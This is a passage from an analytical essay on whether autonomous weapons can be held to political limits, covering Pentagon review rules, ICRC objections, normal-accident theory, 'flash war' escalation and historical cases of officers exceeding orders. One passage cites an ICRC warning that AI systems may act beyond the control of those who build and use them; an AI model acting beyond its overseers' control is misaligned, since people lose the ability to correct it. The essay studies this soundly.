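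A supporter of the chain of command would say that the planners can understand the situation for the weapon. If they know about the technicians, they can exclude that site before launch. If they expect the situation to change quickly, they can order a shorter search. This works only if somebody has told them why the strip exists and intelligence about the technicians reaches them in time.

### A standard without a minimum

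The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances in which a weapon operates.

In Work's view, a force meets the standard if the weapon's choice of target follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Deveraux would consider it met if a trained and certified staff had carefully planned a lawful attack. The squadron in the invented case could pass both tests before launch, whether its drones would search for ten minutes or ten hours. Work adds that whoever authorises an attack must have "sufficient information" about the weapon, the target and any civilians nearby, but he doesn't say how much is sufficient.

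Supporters reply that a single minimum would suit some weapons and make others useless. Work gives the example of the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions, each of which selects a vehicle. They attack within seconds, so live supervision would take 40 operators. He warns that under such a rule, commanders might use less precise, unguided weapons that could harm more civilians.

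That is a good argument against requiring live supervision of every weapon, but it doesn't rule out other minimum requirements, such as a limit on search time near towns. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. He would rather ban a few things than allow only a short list of targets, because bans would let commanders judge the remaining cases in context.

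### Updates after approval

Senior officials approve a weapon as it stands. A month later, engineers might add a new type of enemy radar to its target library, which might make the weapon more likely to attack an airport radar with a similar signal. The directive requires a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. Other changes still need testing, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for developments that require further tests.

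The service makes the first judgment about whether a change is big enough to require a new review, and it may want the update badly. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. Even if every judgment is honest, a long series of small updates could produce a weapon that the reviewers would have rejected at the start.

Updates also correct faults, so the U.S. Department of Defense insists that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly. Supporters can also cite a newer safeguard, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software.

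At the same time, the Pentagon's leaders want faster approvals. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the services not to repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. He also said that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he left the rules on using these weapons unchanged and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay. Delay is a real risk for troops under attack by drones, but a reviewer in a hurry is less likely to discover that a change is material.

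Some of the software that affects an attack is outside the weapon. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive applies only to weapons. If the Pentagon decides that targeting software is not a weapon, an update to that software could change which radars go into the drones' mission data without a senior review of the software.

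## The view that machines will exceed limits set from afar

Sceptics doubt that careful preparation before launch can keep an autonomous weapon within its limits. Some want to prohibit certain autonomous weapons, while others would allow most under tighter control.

### Not knowing the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, raises one objection. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* starts from the fact that the user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

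The laws of war forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), Spoljaric asked how users of an autonomous weapon can judge this if they don't know what it will hit.

Suppose the drones in the invented case could find ten radars, nine in open country and one beside a hospital, where a strike would kill 50 patients. A commander who could judge only the search as a whole would expect an average of five deaths per strike, and might accept that. A commander who could judge each radar separately would attack only the nine in open country, and no patients would die.

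Careful planning before launch does not remove the problem. In April 1999, an American crew attacked a suspected radar site in Serbia, using coordinates from a command centre and a weapon they steered through a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites the case to show how a person can act as a fail-safe when a plan turns out to be wrong.

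Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain the loss of control using philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition. A commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. In the invented case, the drones attack an hour after launch, and by then the enemy may have moved a mobile radar next to a school.

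Software that keeps learning after activation makes prediction harder still. The ICRC (2026) argues that users cannot understand or predict such a weapon, which may make it indiscriminate by nature. In November 2026, the organisation warned that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026). A weapon that follows a short list of fixed criteria avoids this problem, but its user still doesn't know the target.

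A cabinet that sends soldiers into battle doesn't know whom they will shoot either. Sceptics answer that the soldier who fires does know, and can judge that particular attack. However, soldiers can judge badly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

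Uncertainty about the target matters less where there is little else to hit, as with the CAPTOR mine. The ICRC (2019) said that the problem grows as the task or surroundings become more complex, and as the weapon is allowed to operate for longer and over a wider area.

### Complex and tightly linked systems

Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, is more concerned about accidents. He assumes that an autonomous weapon can attack lawfully under most conditions, so his argument would still apply if Arkin's machines worked as Arkin hopes.

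He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled" will sometimes fail however careful people are. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to another too fast for people to step in. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, since anyone can see which will fall next. A large hospital is complex but less tightly coupled, because staff who notice something odd in a patient's notes can usually stop and ask.

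The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Another valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

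Something similar could happen to a drone in the invented case. Suppose jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable, so the software compares the ground below with stored photographs instead. A river has flooded since the photographs were taken, so the software calculates that the drone is nine kilometres farther from the border than it is. The drone finds the radar 12 kilometres from the border, but its governor calculates the distance as 21 and allows the attack. Each part has worked as its designers intended, and nobody is in contact with the drone to notice the mistake.

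Testers can look for such combinations but cannot try them all. Scharre reports that rigorous checking has in some cases reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain even at those rates, although many might be harmless.

A low failure rate can also mislead leaders. A weapon that attacks friendly forces in one of every 10,000 encounters would do so about 100 times in a campaign with a million encounters. Leaders may not even receive a realistic estimate. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

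Perrow's theory also raises a difficulty about who should be in charge. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that a tightly linked system needs central authority because a small mishap can spread quickly, but a complex system needs decisions by people on the spot who understand it. Drones out of contact have neither a central authority directing them nor people on the spot to make decisions.

### The same fault in every weapon

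Identical weapons share their faults, as the twelve drones with the wrong map did. Scharre argues that a fleet of machines could therefore cause a catastrophe even if each machine failed less often than a person.

Suppose 100 pilots each fly one mission a day, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking the wrong place. If their mistakes are independent, they will make one a day on average, and five or more on only about one day in 300. Now suppose 100 drones share a fault that an unusual kind of jamming triggers on one day in 100. They also average one mistake a day, but they make 100 on the day of the jamming and none on the other days. A neutral neighbour might accept an apology for one stray bomb, but it would probably treat 100 as an act of war.

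A shared software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers knew about the date line but had not discovered how the software would react to it.

Enemies have a strong reason to search for faults that drones share, because a decoy that fools one may fool all of them. Drones can also make mistakes that no soldier would make. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

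The harm also depends on how much a weapon can do before anyone can stop it. Scharre compares several weapons that could carry the same faulty radar seeker. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar chosen by a person, and if it hits the wrong one, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone might patrol for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

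Human mistakes are less independent than the calculation assumes. Several sources led Ramos to the same wrong conclusion, and one false intelligence report can mislead a whole air force. A government can also make its machines less alike. It could fit the drones with two targeting programs from different suppliers and allow an attack only when both agree, or test new software on a few drones before installing it on the rest. These precautions would make a fleet-wide error less likely, though two programs that use the same map would still share the map's errors.

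### Organisations with long safe records

Critics of Perrow point to "high-reliability organisations", which have run dangerous technology for decades with few accidents. Their staff study failures and near misses, defer to whoever knows most about a problem, and move authority between headquarters and the people on the spot as the situation requires. An organisation that can do this well need not choose between central and local control.

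The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

Scharre accepts the record but doubts that every force with autonomous weapons could match it. Even among submarine fleets, the Soviet and Russian accident rate has been far higher. A submarine also has a crew aboard who can respond when something goes wrong. Competition may make good habits harder to establish. Maas (2018) warns in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that technologies that spread quickly or operate under competitive pressure can disrupt the arrangements that govern them.

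*Machine Failing* criticises both sides for focusing on what happens after a weapon enters service. It cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. It also argues that some accidents have familiar causes, as when a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile in 1991 because of a timing error that specialists already knew how to fix. It recommends involving troops much earlier in the development of the software they will use.

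This gives some support to the chain-of-command view, because better procurement could prevent accidents of that kind. It is weaker evidence against Perrow's claim that people cannot identify every dangerous combination beforehand, since almost any accident looks preventable once investigators have traced its cause.

### Machines reacting to machines

Accidents could spread further if both sides used autonomous weapons. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, among others, fear that such weapons could react to one another faster than leaders could intervene. Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", by analogy with the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

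On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the official report, a trading program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and other firms' high-speed programs reacted to it. Later research disputed that account, and US prosecutors accused a London trader of manipulating the market, but automated trading at least made the crash worse. Regulators have since introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but wars have no regulator with the power to halt them.

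A simple model shows when such an exchange would grow. Suppose each attack by side A provokes an average of *b* attacks by side B, and each of those provokes an average of *a* attacks by side A. Every full round then multiplies the number of attacks by *a* × *b*. The exchange dies out if

*a* × *b* < 1,

and otherwise it tends to continue until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out. With *a* = *b* = 2, one mistaken attack leads to 256 attacks in the fourth full round. If each round takes 30 seconds, that is two minutes after the mistake, probably before an officer could brief a minister.

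One side can sometimes prevent this on its own. If its weapons return fire after only one attack in five (*a* = 0.2), the exchange dies out unless the enemy launches at least five attacks in reply to each one (*b* ≥ 5). But the government may not know *b*, because the enemy keeps its software secret. Weapons that rarely return fire may also be easy to destroy.

The comparison with markets is also imperfect. A trade takes a fraction of a second and costs little, while many weapons take minutes to reach a target and armed forces have a limited supply of them. The danger is greatest when many fast weapons are already close together, as they might be during a crisis.

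### Who may start a war

In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) considers weapons that a government deploys in peacetime. He imagines a system that monitors armed groups around the world. One day it predicts an imminent attack and strikes first, before officials can respond. He supposes that the threat is real and that the system kills no more people than necessary, then asks, "Who went to war here?"

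In the tradition that Phillips draws on, a war is just only if a proper authority begins it, usually a state that represents its citizens. He argues that a machine cannot be such an authority. One reply is that the government authorised the machine in advance. Giving advance authority to use force if stated conditions arise is called pre-delegation. Phillips answers that the people in whose name a war is fought and the people it is meant to help should both be able to veto it, which neither group can do once a machine has started the war.

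This is a good objection to giving a machine broad authority to judge threats. It is weaker when the machine may act only under narrow, publicly known conditions, such as when a ship's defences may shoot down approaching missiles. A legislature could debate that rule beforehand and repeal it later. The objection also applies less to weapons used in a war that a government has already begun. Even then, if one of the drones in the invented example crossed the border and struck the neutral neighbour, it might start a second war that the cabinet had tried to avoid.

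Phillips thinks some people will prefer to give up the requirement of proper authority, since human governments have also started unjust wars. He does not conclude that states must ban such weapons, and writes that "regulation need not necessitate prohibition".

### Bans and stricter limits

Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They fear unlawful killings, biased software and a loss of accountability, and they want rules in place before armed forces depend on the weapons.

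The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Cordula Droege, an ICRC official, said it was "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Scharre, who proposes no general ban, wants people to approve individual targets wherever communications allow, and armed forces to accept the extra risk of full autonomy only when the military need is very great.

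Amoroso and Tamburrini would make strong human control the default for all weapons. A person would either find and choose the target or choose among several suggested by a program. Weaker control would be lawful only where states had agreed on an exception that specified the weapon's task, surroundings and capabilities.

They suggest a few exceptions. A program might select a target for a person to approve if planners had already chosen that target and the operator only had to confirm that nothing had changed. The same arrangement might be acceptable in a desert or on the high seas, where no civilians are present. A weapon might start attacks itself, with a person able to veto each one, if it only defended against objects such as incoming missiles. They would allow attacks without further human involvement only if the time and area were so narrow that the choice of target was clearly a person's.

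The default matters most for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal would require strong human control over a new kind of weapon until states agreed otherwise, while the ICRC's would allow the weapon within certain restrictions unless it was unpredictable or targeted people. The stricter default closes more loopholes, but states would have to agree on every exception. At Geneva in November 2026, they could not even agree that a future instrument should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

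The stricter default would also rule out the drones in the invented case, since nobody could choose their targets after they lost contact. The air force would need a more reliable link, perhaps to a crewed aircraft nearby, or have to leave some radars unattacked.

### Evidence that could decide between the sides

A fair comparison would count how often weapons and soldiers break the same limits on the same kind of mission. Measuring rare errors takes many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*, so they would need around 30,000 trials without a mistake to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. They would also have to vary the weather, the jamming and the enemy's tactics, because even that many trials would reveal little about a shared fault if none included the conditions that trigger it.

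A safe record alone cannot refute Perrow, because he predicts accidents only over a long enough period. The causes of accidents would be more informative. If investigators usually found faults that someone had already reported, that would suggest better organisations and procurement could prevent most accidents. Perrow's theory would look stronger if they usually found combinations of faults that nobody had considered.

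Phillips's objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so accident figures cannot refute it. He and supporters of pre-delegation disagree about whether consent given in advance is enough.

Governments could test the sceptics' claim about escalation by running exercises in which two teams design their weapons' software separately and then pit the weapons against each other in simulation. Frequent runaway exchanges would support the sceptics, especially if the exchanges continued after each team added its own circuit breakers. A long series of exercises in which the exchanges died out would count against the claim, though a real enemy's software might behave differently.

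## How well distant authorities have restrained human subordinates

Distant governments have often kept their subordinates within limits, but some subordinates have started wars and annexed territory without orders from their governments. Nobody has counted how often soldiers break political limits, so there is no single human error rate to compare with that of autonomous weapons. Historians and political scientists have instead studied particular wars and kinds of breach.

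### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treats American civilian leaders as principals and officers as their agents. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirk" when they follow the military's preferences instead. An officer can shirk without being lazy or openly disobedient, for example by exaggerating the number of troops an operation would need or by carrying out an order so slowly that it fails.

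Civilians can leave officers alone and judge the results, or monitor them intrusively by demanding reports and questioning details. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, a review of the book, explains that civilians monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. Officers consider whether civilians are likely to catch and punish them.

Feaver tests this theory on the Cold War and the 1990s, including disputes over when and how to use force. The main rival theory is that of the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who thought civilians kept control best by giving professional officers a free hand in military matters. Feaver finds that civilians instead monitored officers intrusively during the Cold War, and officers mostly worked. Intrusive monitoring continued in the 1990s, but officers shirked more. He attributes the change to wider disagreement between the two sides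 and to officers being less likely to expect punishment under President Clinton.

The contrast suggests that monitoring does little without a credible penalty. The contrast can't show how much the penalty mattered on its own, because the end of the Cold War changed many other things and nobody can directly observe what punishment an officer expects. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's theory, which would help explain why officers facing similar penalties behave differently. Most of Feaver's cases concern senior officers dealing with Washington, and they are much easier to watch than a unit out of contact.

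Civilians do not always punish shirking that they discover. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two generals they consider clearly insubordinate. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Colin Powell helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly but kept his post.

### Outsiders who report breaches

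A government can also learn about its own forces from foreigners. Benvenisti and Cohen (2014), in *War is Governance*, argue that this is a main reason why states accept the laws of war. They think governments need these laws to control their own troops, as well as for the reasons scholars usually give, which are morality and each side's fear of retaliation.

Benvenisti and Cohen argue that a president thinks about the peace that will follow a war, a general about winning it, and a soldier about surviving the next assault. The soldier may therefore harm civilians in ways that damage the president's plans, and the president is unlikely to see it happen. But if both sides have agreed to the same written rules, the victims, neutral states and the Red Cross can recognise a breach and complain about it. Benvenisti and Cohen call these outsiders "fire alarms". In their example from 1982, Israel's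 prime minister learned from an American envoy that his army had entered Beirut. They say the defence minister and the chief of staff had defied his orders.

The theory predicts that states with strong armies should want these laws more than weak states do. A strong army is more likely to invade other countries and govern foreign civilians, so its government has more to fear from indiscipline. Benvenisti and Cohen point out that in the late nineteenth century the stronger European powers pressed for clearer rules on occupation, while weaker countries held back. They also cite data showing that low-ranking soldiers committed most violations in wars between 1900 and 1991.

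Fire alarms, or reports of violations by third parties, help only a government that wants to enforce the rules. Benvenisti and Cohen accept that in a war for survival, a government and its army may want the same things, and the government then has less reason to enforce the rules. They also think that better technology for monitoring soldiers has reduced modern armies' interest in new rules. Weapons that record everything they do could reduce that interest further.

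### Territory taken without orders

Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* offers a rare count of large breaches. It examines 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion and kept it. Anderson could classify 251 of them by who gave the order, and in 55 of those, or 22 per cent, people on the spot had acted without authority from the capital. In 1865, for example, General Mikhail Cherniaev conquered Tashkent for Russia on his own initiative.

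In territories without a telegraph station, 38 per cent of the seizures were unauthorised, compared with 8 per cent in territories with one. After Anderson controlled for the date, the distance from the capital, the strength of the state's institutions and several other factors, a station still lowered the share by about 23 percentage points. Distance had no clear effect of its own, although unauthorised seizures took place about 7,000 kilometres from the capital on average and authorised ones about 5,500. Distance seems to have mattered mainly because it delayed news and orders.

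Governments often kept the territory their subordinates had taken. By the time the news arrived, the country had already paid for the conquest, the public might be celebrating, and withdrawal would look humiliating. Leaders were more willing to give territory back when keeping it risked a war. Russia, for example, returned the Ili region to China in 1881 after occupying it for almost ten years. In the monitoring model, an officer who expects his government to keep his conquest has little reason to fear discovery.

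The 22 per cent is a share of successful expansions, not the rate at which officers disobeyed. Anderson left out failed attempts because the records are too thin, and he suspects that leaders hid some unauthorised successes to avoid looking incompetent. A telegraph line did not guarantee control, since ten of the 55 cases happened where one existed. When Japan's Kwantung Army invaded Manchuria in 1931, Tokyo could not make its officers obey even though it could reach them. Anderson also cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that about one in five attempted conquests since 1950 may have involved forces acting without civilian orders.

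### Submarines out of contact

During the First World War, submarines again put officers out of their governments' reach. A German captain had unreliable wireless contact far from home and none while submerged, so he might know only the orders in force when he sailed. His government meanwhile changed those orders several times.

The traditional rules for attacking trade required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target for a hidden gun. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which captains could sink enemy merchant ships without warning but were to spare neutral ones. The orders, which Admiral Reinhard Scheer later printed in his memoirs, included a promise not to hold a captain responsible for a mistake made despite great care.

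In May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. The German government feared that the United States would enter the war, but the navy played down the danger. In June the Kaiser secretly ordered captains to spare large passenger liners. In August another captain sank the liner *Arabic* and said he thought it was about to ram his submarine. The government then promised publicly not to sink liners without warning, and the navy withdrew most of its submarines from the waters west of Britain.

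In early 1916 captains returned with permission to attack some merchant ships without warning, but they were still forbidden to attack passenger steamers. On 24 March Herbert Pustkuchen, the captain of UB-29, saw a ship in the English Channel with a crowd on deck. He took it for a minelayer carrying troops and torpedoed it. The ship was the *Sussex*, a French passenger ferry, and at least 50 people died.

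Berlin relied at first on Pustkuchen's report and told Washington that something else, perhaps a mine, had damaged the *Sussex*. But the ferry had stayed afloat, and American officers found pieces of a German torpedo in the wreck. This was a fire alarm of the kind Benvenisti and Cohen describe, since foreigners used physical evidence to show a government that its own captain's report was wrong. President Wilson threatened to break off relations. On 4 May Germany promised that its submarines would sink merchant ships only after warning them, and would save the people aboard, unless the ships fled or resisted. It soon admitted the attack and said it had punished Pustkuchen, but he continued to command submarines until he died at sea in 1917.

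The new limit was easier to apply because a captain had to stop every merchant ship and no longer had to tell a ferry from a minelayer through a periscope. Scheer thought this too dangerous and recalled his submarines from the campaign against trade, which Feaver might well call shirking. When the campaign resumed in October under the stricter rules, German submarines sank more than 300,000 tons of shipping a month, so the limit had not made it useless. Some captains still attacked without warning, and several Americans died on the steamer *Marina* that month. But the limit held well enough to keep the United States out of the war until Germany's leaders themselves abandoned the limit in February 1917.

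### The Lavelle affair

Pustkuchen's orders were clear enough that his government admitted he had broken them. Officials still disagree about what orders were given to General John Lavelle, who commanded the American air war in Vietnam from 1971.

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 but continued to send reconnaissance aircraft over the country with fighters to protect them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*, the fighters could attack only if the enemy fired at American aircraft or "activated" a radar against them. A device in the cockpit sounded a tone when a missile radar locked on.

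*Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) describes how this rule became harder to apply. In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their radars, which let missile crews use tracking data from other sites and switch on their own radar only at the last moment. Pilots then had little or no warning, and missiles destroyed two aircraft in December. Lavelle concluded that the enemy's radar was always active against any aircraft over the North, and that his pilots could therefore attack whether or not they heard a tone.

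After a raid on an airfield on 23 January 1972, a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction". He later said he had meant them to report a reaction by radar. His director of operations told the unit to say the enemy had fired, and analysts entered anti-aircraft fire on a form that had no box for radar. The analysts did the same after later raids, while accurate accounts went up the chain of command separately. Lonnie Franks, a sergeant who worked on the false reports, wrote to his senator. An Air Force inspector then counted 28 unauthorised missions, and the Air Force removed Lavelle. He retired two ranks lower, as a major general.

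Evidence about what Lavelle's superiors wanted came out later. WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012) reports that Lavelle said Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had told him to interpret the rules liberally in the field and not to ask Washington for a ruling. Laird confirmed in 2007 that he had authorised a liberal reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general’s exoneration gains new urgency* (2010). White House tapes show that on 3 February 1972 President Nixon said American commanders could attack missile sites, and added, "Do it, but don't say it." That June he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he felt uneasy about giving Lavelle "a bad rap", The Spokesman-Review reports. In public he said the Air Force had been right to remove Lavelle.

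An Air Force board decided in 2009 that Lavelle had enough authority for the raids. A year later, two leading senators said that declassified documents "contradict the conclusion" that he had it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Justice Rejected*. In 2024 Congress posthumously raised his rank by one step, to one below the rank he had held in Vietnam.

Clodfelter thinks that Lavelle broke no rules and deserves his full rank. Laird's advice supports this view, and so do the accurate reports of most of the disputed raids, which reached Nixon and drew no complaint. But Nixon's words can't have authorised the raids flown before February, and Lavelle did not know what Nixon had said. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, had told Lavelle's superior that an attack on a radar site broke the rules and must not be repeated.

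An autonomous weapon would have followed its instructions, but officials in Washington would still have disagreed about what those instructions should be. It would have held fire on many of these flights under a rule that required a missile radar to lock on, and attacked under Lavelle's definition of "activated".

### What restrains soldiers

Orders from the capital reach soldiers who may be tired, bored or angry. Devorah Manekin, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, interviewed and surveyed former Israeli conscripts who had served among Palestinians during the uprising of the early 2000s. She distinguishes violence that commanders order from violence that soldiers begin themselves. Some unordered violence is opportunistic, such as looting or beating someone out of boredom, but soldiers also use force without orders because they think it serves the mission.

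Manekin found that soldiers who had spent longer deployed among civilians were more likely to take part in opportunistic violence, and that strong control within the unit reduced this effect. A government can act on both findings by rotating units sooner and choosing better junior commanders. Both measures would do less to restrain soldiers who think they are helping, especially if their commanders quietly approve.

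The Red Cross's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) covers armed groups and state armies, including those of Australia and the Philippines. It concludes that legal training works better when instructors connect the law to soldiers' own values, and that peer pressure can strengthen or undo formal training. Much of this evidence comes from what fighters say about their norms, which may differ from what they do in combat.

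Warner and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in a 2011 study in *The Lancet*. They gave anonymous questionnaires to soldiers of an American brigade in Iraq before and after training in battlefield ethics. The share who reported damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so a quieter period in the war could explain part of the change, and some soldiers may have learned which answers were expected. The rise in willingness to report still matters because soldiers often see misconduct that inspectors cannot.

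### Directing tactics from the capital

Good communications also tempt leaders to make decisions that people on the spot could make better. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam themselves, often over lunch on Tuesdays. They also allowed few strikes within 25 to 30 nautical miles of the Chinese border, because Johnson feared China would enter the war as it had in Korea.

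The border strip, which resembles the one in the invented case, worked fairly well. China did not openly join the war, even after its fighters shot down two American bombers that strayed across the border in August 1967. It may have had its own reasons for staying out. The selection of individual targets is harder to defend. Officers complained that approval came too late and that the enemy learned which places were safe.

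Drone video has also tempted generals to make decisions they would otherwise leave to subordinates. In 2009, P. W. Singer, an American writer on military robots, described a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video of a compound, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. A general who does this has less time for the rest of the war, and junior officers may learn to wait for instructions.

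In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen defends close political involvement in war. He argues that Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion were successful war leaders partly because they questioned their generals about details. This is a better argument for asking questions than for choosing bombs. A minister who asks to see the map loaded into the drones might notice that the strip is 10 kilometres wide instead of 20, but trying to approve every dive from the capital will be too slow for some attacks.

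### Which controls carry over to machines

Penalties restrained officers who expected their government to discover a breach and object to it. They can still restrain the people who load and launch a weapon, but the government should have a source of information outside the squadron. Franks went outside his chain of command, and the American officers at the *Sussex* had a torpedo to examine. A drone's flight record could also provide independent evidence if someone outside the squadron received a copy.

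Fast communications do less to restrain autonomous weapons than they did to restrain officers. A telegraph line probably restrained officers even when nobody was using it, because they knew their government would soon learn what they had done. A radio link does not deter a drone, so it helps only if someone notices a mistake and sends an order in time. Governments that gave officers authority in advance, even over nuclear weapons, also relied on the officers to understand the government's aims, and a drone lacks that understanding.

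Training soldiers in values has no direct counterpart for machines, but machines also don't need shorter deployments to prevent the opportunistic violence that Manekin studied.

Arkin's argument that a commander can accept the loss of a robot applies well to submarines. Captains like Pustkuchen fired while submerged partly because surfacing could kill them and their crews. A navy could order uncrewed submarines to surface and look more closely, if it was willing to pay to replace the ones it lost.

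Leaders' reactions to a breach will matter as much with machines as they did with Cherniaev and Lavelle. Suppose the drones destroy the radar 12 kilometres from the neutral border, the neighbour does not respond, and the cabinet congratulates the squadron. The commander will have less reason to set the line correctly next time, even though the praise will not change how the drones behave.

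## Whether a political limit can be written for a machine to follow

After the *Sussex* attack, Germany ordered its submarine captains to stop every merchant ship before attacking it. A machine could have followed this order more easily than the one it replaced, because the new order depended less on a captain's judgment of what a distant ship was. Officials can rewrite many political limits in this way, but some limits no longer serve their purpose once rewritten.

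As a rough test, a political limit can be written for a machine if someone who doesn't know the reason for it could still tell whether an attack broke it. Anyone with a map and a clock can check "not within 20 kilometres of the border" and "not after six in the morning". To check "do nothing that might bring the neighbour into the war", they would need to know a good deal about the neighbour's government and what it fears.

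### Limits that become settings

Limits on area and duration translate best into machine instructions. An area becomes a list of coordinates and a duration becomes a timer. To stay within these limits, a drone has to measure only its own position and the time, and needs no information about the target.

A limit on the number of attacks is nearly as easy to set. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can attack only once, so the number launched is also the maximum number of attacks. Reusable drones need a counter. If twelve of them have a combined limit of twenty attacks but cannot communicate with one another, planners have to divide the attacks among them beforehand. Some drones may then use up their share while others find no targets.

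A limit on target type is harder because the drone has to measure its surroundings. Engineers replace "enemy air-defence radar" with a list of frequencies and pulse patterns, or with a shape in an image. Even with a precise description, the drone can misidentify what it finds. How often such errors matter depends heavily on what else is in the search area.

### How the search area affects mistakes

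The formula *d* × *A* × *p* gives the average number of mistakes in a search, but a government also needs to know what share of the attacks will be mistakes. Suppose an area holds *R* radars and *N* similar objects, and the software recognises a radar with probability *s* and mistakes a similar object for one with probability *p*. On average, the share of declared targets that are false is roughly

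*N* × *p* ÷ (*R* × *s* + *N* × *p*).

In an illustrative case, an area holds 4 target radars and 400 similar objects, such as weather radars and radio masts. The software recognises 95 per cent of the target radars and mistakes 1 per cent of the other objects for targets. On average it declares 3.8 true targets and 4 false ones, so about half of the targets it declares are wrong, even though it classifies nearly every object correctly.

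Planners then shrink the area so that it holds the same 4 radars but only 40 similar objects. False targets fall to 0.4, about one in ten of the total. The table shows some variations.

| Case | True targets | False targets | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large area | 3.8 | 4 | 51% |
| Large area, software recognises every radar | 4 | 4 | 50% |
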